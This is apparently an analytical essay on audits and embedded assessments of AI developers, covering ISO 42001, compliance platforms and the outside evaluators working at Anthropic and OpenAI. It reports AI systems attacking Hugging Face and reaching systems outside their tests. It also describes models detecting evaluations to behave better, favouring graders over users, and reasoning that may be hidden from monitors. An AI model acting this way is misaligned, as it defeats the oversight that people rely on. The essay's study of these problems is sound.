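The audit team's leader must normally have taken part in three ISO 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the rule appeared, so for up to two years after 2025, three ISO 27001 audits will do instead. A security specialist doing their first AI audit could therefore apparently lead the audit of a frontier developer in 2026. That person might be very good at checking who can reach a model's files but much less good at judging whether the company tests the model for the right dangers.

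Before the audit, the client has to report any information that it wants to withhold, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. However, a certification body that refuses to go ahead may lose the client.

Accreditation started before ISO 42006 existed. Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's accredited certificate in December 2024, and Anthropic's followed a month later. The bodies that accredited the certifiers must have relied on more general criteria. ISO 42006 now gives them a common set of criteria, which the British standards body BSI considers necessary for what its *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls "a new certification market". BSI also sells certification in that market. Accreditation bodies don't normally publish what they see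 when they watch a certifier at work, so buyers have nothing like the PCAOB's inspection reports to consult.

### What the developers' certificates cover

Anthropic's certificate covers its "AI management system" and comes from Schellman, a firm accredited by the US accreditation body ANAB. Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for finding and reducing risks, and hoped it would further assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". The description is a fair account of what an ISO 42001 audit covers, but the statement about commitment to safety encourages readers to conclude more than the audit supports, because a company can have an orderly process and still set the wrong limits.

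The certificate's exact scope is also hard for outsiders to learn. Anthropic lists the certificate on a page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs readers to its trust portal for the documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows a date but not the scope or the issuer.

Other companies' certificates name specific products. Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Schellman certified several separate management systems at Oracle, each tied to particular services. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a good model for presenting this kind of information. Its grid has a row for each enterprise product and a column for each security or privacy framework, so customers can quickly see whether an audit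 covered the product they are buying.

Naming products may lead readers to think that the auditors approved the products themselves. Salesforce told customers that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation" for Agentforce, its AI agents, and for two other products. Certifiers receive accreditation, not the companies they certify, and the standard covers the management behind the products. ISO 42006 requires a certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. Few customers will see the notice, because they read the marketing page and not the certificate.

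Microsoft's 2026 audit ended with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. An ISO certificate doesn't list the tests performed, so an outsider can't tell whether this result reflects an excellent system or a shallow audit.

### How platforms sell it

Compliance platforms have added ISO 42001 to their services. Delve, which denies the allegations about its SOC 2 reports, offers it on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, alongside SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several others. The listing advertises "AI agents" that adapt the work to each customer, collect evidence and help prepare for audits. It gives no specific timeline for ISO 42001. Amazon says it does not vouch for vendors' descriptions.

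The customer reviews there are enthusiastic and date from before DeepDelver's article. In February 2026, one reviewer had used Delve for two months for both a Type I and a Type II report. If the Type II report was already finished, it must have covered a very short period or one that began before the customer joined.

Secfix, a rival on the same page, claims to automate "up to 90% of the effort" for ISO 27001, SOC 2 and other certifications. DeepDelver estimated that doing compliance properly takes more than 200 hours, so automating 90% would leave about 20. But if 60 of the 200 hours went to work that needs people, such as choosing risk limits, interviewing staff and holding the management review, software that did everything else instantly would save only 70%. The share that needs people is probably higher for ISO 42001 than for ISO 27001, because software cannot look up how a chatbot might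 harm a teenager the way it can read a cloud setting.

A small company with one AI product could plausibly draft its policies and statement of applicability in a few weeks. A company that already has ISO 27001 certification can reuse much of its management system, since ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure. A company starting from scratch should usually need several months to get certified, because it has to run the system for a while before an internal auditor has anything to audit. But the standard sets no minimum period, so a lenient certifier could accept a much shorter one.

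### Whether certified companies do better

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that the link between good process and good outcomes in AI is widely accepted but still a premise, and that proving it would take long-term studies across many fields. ISO 42001 is too new for such studies, so the best evidence comes from older ISO standards.

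*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar ones that didn't, among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster and raised wages more. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their pollution more than uncertified ones.

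Both results are encouraging, but the companies chose to get certified, rather than being assigned certificates at random as auditors were in the Gujarat study. A well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive, and matching it with a similar company can't remove every difference. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that, among plants certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard well performed better than those that had implemented it poorly. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how well a plant has implemented the standard.

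The results may carry over only partly to AI. A plant manager can measure emissions every day and see whether the new routines are working. A developer trying to prevent a rare catastrophe may go years without one even if its routines are useless, so it has much less chance to learn from its own results.

Certifiers avoid promising results. EY CertifyPoint, for example, states on Google's quality-management certificate that the certificate is not meant to express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation against the standard. EY CertifyPoint says this is because its assessment relied on samples.

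Kim and colleagues propose examining both the process and its results. Their assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, scores the process against a list of good practices, and analyses data, models and test results. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each tool. But two trials by the method's own designers are weak evidence, and neither tool resembles a frontier model.

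### Certificates with tests and insurance

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme that does test the product. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025 with $15 million from investors. The scheme covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers repeatedly try to make the agent misbehave, for example by tricking it into leaking a customer's data. The company behind the agent can then buy insurance against some of the damage the agent might cause.

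Insurance could correct the incentives created when companies pay their own auditors. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year per AI agent to cover a single loss of $5 million. If 1% of insured agents cause such a loss each year, the insurer breaks even before its operating costs. If careless testing lets in agents with a 3% annual chance of causing such a loss, the insurer pays out an average of $150,000 a year for each one and loses $100,000. An ordinary certifier loses nothing when its client's product fails, unless it is sued or its reputation suffers.

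The incentive weakens if the firm that sets the standard only earns a commission while another insurer pays the claims, because the firm then profits from every extra certificate and loses little when one is bad. Insurance also does little to prevent the largest harms. If an agent caused $1 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would pay only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend much on preventing the other $995 million of damage. AIUC-1 therefore looks more promising for a customer-service agent that invents refunds than for a frontier model that could help someone make a weapon.

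The test also has to match the product. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that aircraft auditors use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. For an AI agent, that means testing the model together with the databases, payment systems and people it works with. They searched 4,259 documents and found 58 AI audits that did something like this. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed schemes like AIUC-1, but the results suggest that these schemes have little tested practice to build on.

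The schemes also create business for the people who promote them. AIUC gains from a standard that makes insurance easier to sell, testers and auditors earn fees, and certified companies get something to show customers. These incentives don't mean the tests are bad. An insurer should eventually have the data to compare how often certified and uncertified agents cause claims in similar work, and publishing that comparison would be a useful check.

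### The case for cheap compliance

AI can also do the compliance work itself, including drafting policies, collecting evidence, running tests and judging the results. O'Keefe and Frazier, two legal scholars who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, think this could make strict rules more affordable. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) begins with the current cost of compliance. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and one study the paper cites found that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

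They expect AI agents to take over many of the tasks that an AI safety law might require, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, watching for incidents and writing reports to regulators. Other burdens would remain, because an agent can't guard a data centre, some tests need human testers, and no software can shorten a mandatory six-month wait before release. In an article for Lawfare, they add that a company might still have to move resources away from more productive work.

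Suppose a safety law would cost a start-up $1 million a year, of which $700,000 is for work done on computers. If AI makes that work 90% cheaper, the total falls to $370,000. A legislator who thought the law worth $500,000 per start-up should now support it. The saving matters most to small companies, which can't spread a fixed cost over billions in sales.

O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest "automatability triggers". A legislature would pass a rule now, but the rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This addresses the fear that early rules will crush small companies, and legislators wouldn't have to guess when the tools will be ready. It would work poorly for a danger that arises before then.

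Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will drive compliance costs close to zero. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automation will be the only feasible way to comply, because AI systems are becoming too large and changing too fast for people to check by hand. O'Keefe and Frazier are more cautious than Ohm about how far costs will fall, and they warn readers to be sceptical of vendors' claims.

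### When the evidence writes itself

The same tools make it easier to look compliant. An impact assessment used to be some evidence of effort because a convincing one took days to write. An AI model can now write one in minutes for a company that has never considered its system's impacts.

Suppose 80% of the companies that submit an impact assessment really did one and the other 20% fabricated it. If a careful reader catches half the fabrications, 89% of the assessments that pass are real (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1)). If AI makes the fabrications so convincing that the reader catches only 10%, the share falls to 82% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.18)), barely above the 80% that would be real if nobody read them. Easier fabrication will probably tempt more companies too. If 40% fabricate theirs and the reader still catches 10%, only about 63% of those that pass are real.

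*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well AI models judge compliance with the EU AI Act. Researchers had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and legal experts marked where those systems would violate the Act. The researchers then checked whether leading models could reproduce the experts' verdicts. This is a good test of whether a model can apply the law to a document. However, a model could match the experts' verdicts every time without checking that the documented system exists, and that check matters most for catching hollow attestations.

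An imperfect judge can still be very useful if the evidence is real. Suppose a tool reviews 1,000 controls, of which 50 have failed. If it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound controls, it flags 45 real failures and about 48 false ones. A person then has to look closely at 93 controls instead of 1,000, and the tool misses only five failures. An auditor who samples 25 controls would catch far fewer of the failures.

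A false document is more likely to pass when the company can use the same tool as its auditor. The company can test the document in private, see what the tool flags and rewrite it until it passes. If each version independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 89%. A second check by the same model adds little, since it will tend to miss the same problems.

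This affects another of O'Keefe and Frazier's proposals, that a regulator could accept proper use of a compliance tool as evidence of compliance. The word "proper" matters because Delve's customers also used a compliance tool, and if DeepDelver's account is right, some of them proved little more than that they had clicked "accept". A regulator would need to know that the tool reads live systems that the company can't edit, and that someone outside the company chose what it looks for.

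Regulators could test such tools by planting faults. They could ask a volunteer company to leave ten former employees' accounts open, switch off one safety filter and add a false test result to its files, then see which of these faults the tool finds. An automatability trigger could depend on the same trial. If it depended only on the cost of producing a report, the rule could take effect as soon as AI could write convincing reports, even if no one had learned to check them.

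## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices. An assessor who sits among a company's engineers can compare the company's written evidence with what the engineers do, which is much harder to fake than a document.

Outside testing of AI models goes back to at least March 2023, when the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins with GPT-4 and Claude. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often got limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Evaluators also usually tested a nearly finished model, shortly before its release.

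Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. A model can do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before any customer sees it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. The main example in Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The behaviour arose well before the final version of the model, so a test of that version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is right.

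In September 2026, after the attack, both companies promised to give outsiders roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has come closer to doing so.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

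According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish some facts that matter for safety because they would also help criminals or competitors. Instead, it shows them to evaluators, who tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. This makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners.

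Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement covers a different subject.

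| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof before publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
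| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.)

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, six people will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). At 160 hours a month each, that is about 3,800 hours, compared with about 20 that Gradient's quote for two compliance audits would have paid for. Apollo's team will examine training data, test results and saved versions of models from different stages of training. It will then report on whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

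METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It can search the records for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed and design experiments to bring out more of it. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a further assessment of its monitoring.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its staff will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work could still make models safer, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

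Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

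The rules about conversations are probably the most restrictive part. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can ask to speak to others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to do so under these rules.

Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that managers skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this on the employee's word alone. It can look for its own evidence, such as a gap in the test records, or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Asking for corroboration is reasonable, since auditors normally want more than one person's word. But the company under examination should not be able to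 choose which remarks can be quoted, and the right to report a refusal only partly prevents that.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first long report from Anthropic, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used a redaction clause to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

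A company has a plausible reason to withhold evidence that it has found a way to speed up AI research, because that evidence is valuable to rivals, but the public would need the same evidence to judge the danger. METR also found that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Readers of METR's report are better off than readers of a SOC 2 report, who get no list of what is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

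The private evidence made a difference in at least one case. Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was accurate, but nobody outside could have known how close the estimate was to two. (The private version did add that the estimate was more likely too high than too low.)

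OpenAI's agreements give the company similar rights. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce must show OpenAI its report before release and may say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce's full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

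The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than the redactions. If Transluce found that an unreleased model often deceived its users and a released one rarely did, the public would learn only about the released one. The most capable models are usually unreleased, and OpenAI's researchers may already be using them every day.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among seven principles that the company issued in September. Security researchers routinely give software makers this time, because criminals could exploit a published flaw before anyone repairs it. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's safety tests are poor, since criminals can do little with that information and customers are relying on the tests in the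 meantime.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make explicit how much confidence readers should have in an assessment. An assessor who spent a week testing a chatbot and one who spent a year inside the company might both write that a safeguard works, but readers should have much more confidence in the second assessor's conclusion.

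| Level | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | How a particular system behaves | Much of the company's information about it |
| AAL-2 | Whether the company's wider practices support its claims | Fewer of the company's statements |
| AAL-3 | Whether the claims hold across all relevant systems and processes | Few assumptions, but deception remains possible |
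| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Almost nothing |

Suppose that a developer claims its chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests for help with making a chemical weapon. At AAL-1, the developer gives the auditor an account, and the auditor sends 300 such requests and gets 300 refusals. If the chatbot really failed 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be

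0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the claim looks good for requests like the auditor's. But the auditor has trusted the developer that ordinary customers get the same model with the same safety filter.

An AAL-2 auditor would also read the developer's internal test results, interview staff and study how the filter works in practice. The auditor could then find that some business customers can switch the filter off, or that an earlier internal test got a much worse result. The auditor still depends largely on the developer's own records to know which systems exist.

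At AAL-3, the auditor might compare records from separate systems. If the servers sent 10 million answers in one day and the filter checked only 9.6 million, the developer would have to explain the other 400,000. This comparison would probably reveal an honest mistake, but a determined developer could have altered both counts.

An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule that out, along with the possibility that an unfiltered copy runs on machines the developer never declared. Signed hardware records can't reveal undeclared machines, so the auditor would need an independent way to account for the company's computing power.

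Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically and organisationally feasible, and called for research and trials to make them feasible. Nobody has ready-made tools for checking a frontier developer's whole operation, and a company would be reluctant to open all of it to outsiders who might leak its secrets. They also suggest having AI summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This could work, but the auditor would have to trust the AI that wrote the summary.

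"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, since METR can see internal evidence and examine the company's practices as well as its models. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI involve more access than AAL-1 but cover only one part of the company's safety work.

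### AEF-1 and the conditions of an assessment

The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an outside assessor's independence, access and openness. Assurance levels, by contrast, describe how deeply an auditor investigated. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's safety committee.

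Each of these terms has an innocent purpose but also gives OpenAI some influence. For instance, a company could use a security check to keep out an assessor with a reputation for being difficult. Transluce promises to publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The same information about rejected staff would be useful.

Disclosure doesn't make an assessor independent. A reader who learns that OpenAI approved the team can discount the report somewhat, but can't tell what a different team would have found.

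### Unpaid assessors still have something to lose

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them. In the Gujarat model of auditors' incentives, this access takes the place of the fee F. METR can hardly assess a company's internal models without access, so it has a reason not to upset the company that grants it.

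METR also has some protection because it is well known, and a developer that expelled it after a critical report would attract a lot of bad publicity. The companies don't fund it, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. A small accounting firm that depends on one compliance platform for referrals has much less protection.

Philanthropic money can create a different bias. Donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund assessors who report alarming findings, so a nonprofit that keeps concluding that risks are low might find it harder to raise money. METR has so far been willing to call current risks low, which is some evidence against this bias.

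Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it. Accenture is probably large enough to survive the loss of this contract, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing the models are safe.

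Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but shareholders who hope for a better offer would still have reason to avoid a damaging report about a possible buyer.

A bigger difficulty is that few people are qualified to assess frontier AI developers. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists three METR staff as co-authors, alongside two people from Apollo and one from Transluce. The same small community therefore proposes the standards, carries out the assessments and reviews how well they went. Deloitte was in a similar position when it reviewed Arthur Andersen, one of its few large rivals. There is no sign that the AI assessors have been lenient with one another, but they will meet again as colleagues, partners or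 employers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, and standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and some waiting periods. Waiting periods can exclude well-qualified auditors, because a researcher who has just left a frontier developer may be the person who best understands its systems. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, which would have the same hiring problem as an inspectorate for SOC 2 firms.

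### Findings the companies cannot have welcomed

Assessors have nevertheless published criticism of the developers they assess. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used the model. METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how badly people answer such questions. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence.

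In October, METR published a critical review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These are meaningful disagreements, and a hollow assessment would be unlikely to include them. However, the public can see only the disagreements that were published. Earlier in the year, METR ran a trial with four AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It gave each company a private report and included non-public information in the public report only if the companies approved it. Outsiders can't compare the private reports with the public one.

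Both reviews of Anthropic also accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low. A company can more easily let an assessor criticise its reasoning than let one announce that its best model is too dangerous to use. No assessor has yet published such a finding from inside a frontier developer, so nobody knows how a company would respond. If METR concluded that a threshold had been crossed, its arrangement with Anthropic would let it tell the public, but METR could not make the company stop. The audit firm BF Borgers kept taking on clients for years under similar conditions.

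### Findings go out of date quickly

An AI model can change while the assessor is still writing, whereas a financial auditor examines fixed accounts for a year that has already ended. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer changes the model or the software around it, or because people start using it differently.

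METR's November review appeared 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it covered. By then, a developer might have trained a stronger model, changed its filters or given its agents access to more of its systems. The review would still be accurate about July, but readers mostly want to know the situation at the time of publication.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For example, an auditor could write that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as long as it uses a particular model and version 12 of its filter. If the developer installed version 13, the finding would lapse until someone repeated the tests. Software could do much of the work of checking these assumptions continuously, while people assess things that change more slowly, such as how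 managers make decisions.

A rule that audit findings expire automatically when a system changes needs a sensible definition of which changes count. If every small software update cancelled a finding, an auditor could never finish assessing a company that updates its product daily. But if only a new model cancelled a finding, the company could weaken a filter and keep the old finding. SOC 2 auditors have an easier task, because a rule about closing former employees' accounts means much the same six months later.

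### When the model knows it is being tested

An AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, for instance because the task looks artificial, and may then behave better than it would for a real user. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. In related experiments, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what they took to be the grader's preferences over users' instructions. METR met the same problem in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR found the evidence generally clear and the risk low, but worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the tests for misalignment.

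A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, and that an assessor gives it 200 tests. If the model can't tell tests from real work, the chance that it behaves well in all of them is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 29,000. Now suppose it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 1% of tests, and the chance of a clean result rises to 0.99^200, or 13%. If it recognises 98%, the chance is 82%.

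Running more tests helps only up to a point. With 1,000 tests, a model that recognises 98% of them would get a clean result 37% of the time. A model that recognised every test would pass any number of them, just as an auditor who checked all 2,000 closing dates would be satisfied even if every date were forged.

Assessors can partly get around this by examining real work instead of tests, which is one of the best arguments for giving them internal access. Apollo will look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and Transluce will read many transcripts from past training and test runs. Both tasks require more access than an ordinary customer account provides.

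Assessors can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. A line such as "this is probably a test" shows that the model suspects it is being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it down. Training that punishes suspicious reasoning could teach it to leave such thoughts out. METR's proposal for assessing developers therefore includes checking whether training may have suppressed the evidence of worse behaviour. Apollo will look at a similar question at OpenAI, namely whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable at all.

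### Five ways to get a benchmark audit wrong

A test can also mislead when the model's answers aren't tailored to please anyone. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that produces a score, such as how often a model gives truthful answers. An auditor can alter the questions to check whether the score measures what it is supposed to. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should leave the model's answer the same, while reversing the meaning should usually change the answer.

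In July 2026, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, with 200 questions per benchmark, and recorded what went wrong in their own work. They describe five kinds of failure:

1. The change never reaches the model. Their program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring code used a different copy of the question. On two benchmarks, every "altered" question was identical to the original, so the model would have looked perfectly stable.
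2. The software can't read the answers. A program that searched the model's text for its answer understood only 44% of the replies in one case and marked the other 56% as wrong. A change in the score might then reflect a change in phrasing.
3. The scoring departs from the benchmark's own method. One common version of a truthfulness test always lists the correct answers first, which inflates the score of any model that favours early options.
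4. The statistics ignore which answers belong together, which can make a real effect look like chance.
5. The measure suits a different kind of benchmark. When a question about social bias mentions a different group of people, a fair model should give the same answer. A measure that rewards large changes would count this against it.

The statistical mistake is the least obvious. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly, then gets ten of those wrong when the questions are reworded, with no other results changing. Its score falls by 5 percentage points. If the auditor compares each question with its reworded version, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 1.5 points, so the fall is clearly more than chance. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated raises the standard error to about 5 points, which makes the same fall look like chance.

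Li and colleagues assessed each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark against a checklist. Three were unsuitable for the audit, three relied on scoring that nobody had properly validated, two failed a numerical check and two were good enough only for exploration. None could be confirmed, because the researchers had not yet put two of the six checks into practice. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the benchmarks are sound, and a study of two small models can't show how common these faults are elsewhere.

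It does show that such faults happen and are hard to see from outside. The researchers introduced one fault while fixing another. Their new code checked only the words to which the model assigned the highest probabilities, and when the words it needed were not among them, the measured effect of a rewording came out as exactly zero. Readers of a published table would have taken that zero to mean that rewording didn't affect the model. The researchers found the error only by checking the model's raw output for each benchmark, which a reader of the finished audit would not normally have.

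## Audit duties in law and in voluntary commitments

As of December 2026, most of the rules that mention outside auditors for frontier AI let the developer decide whether to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors voluntarily and could end their access. Illinois has made a yearly audit compulsory, while California and New York mainly require disclosure. The EU relies on a voluntary code for the most capable models, and the US federal government has an agreement without penalties.

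### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the Accord on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Three of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests. Anthropic had reported four such cases, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The two-page Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

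In the accord reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises four layers of oversight. The company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will each assess whether the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will receive all the reports.

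The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer monitors a random 10% of what its AI agents do internally. If the software does monitor 10%, the control operates as intended, even though an agent that misbehaves once has a 90% chance of escaping notice. A good auditor would object that 10% is too low, but the Accord doesn't clearly require that opinion.

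On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
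| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

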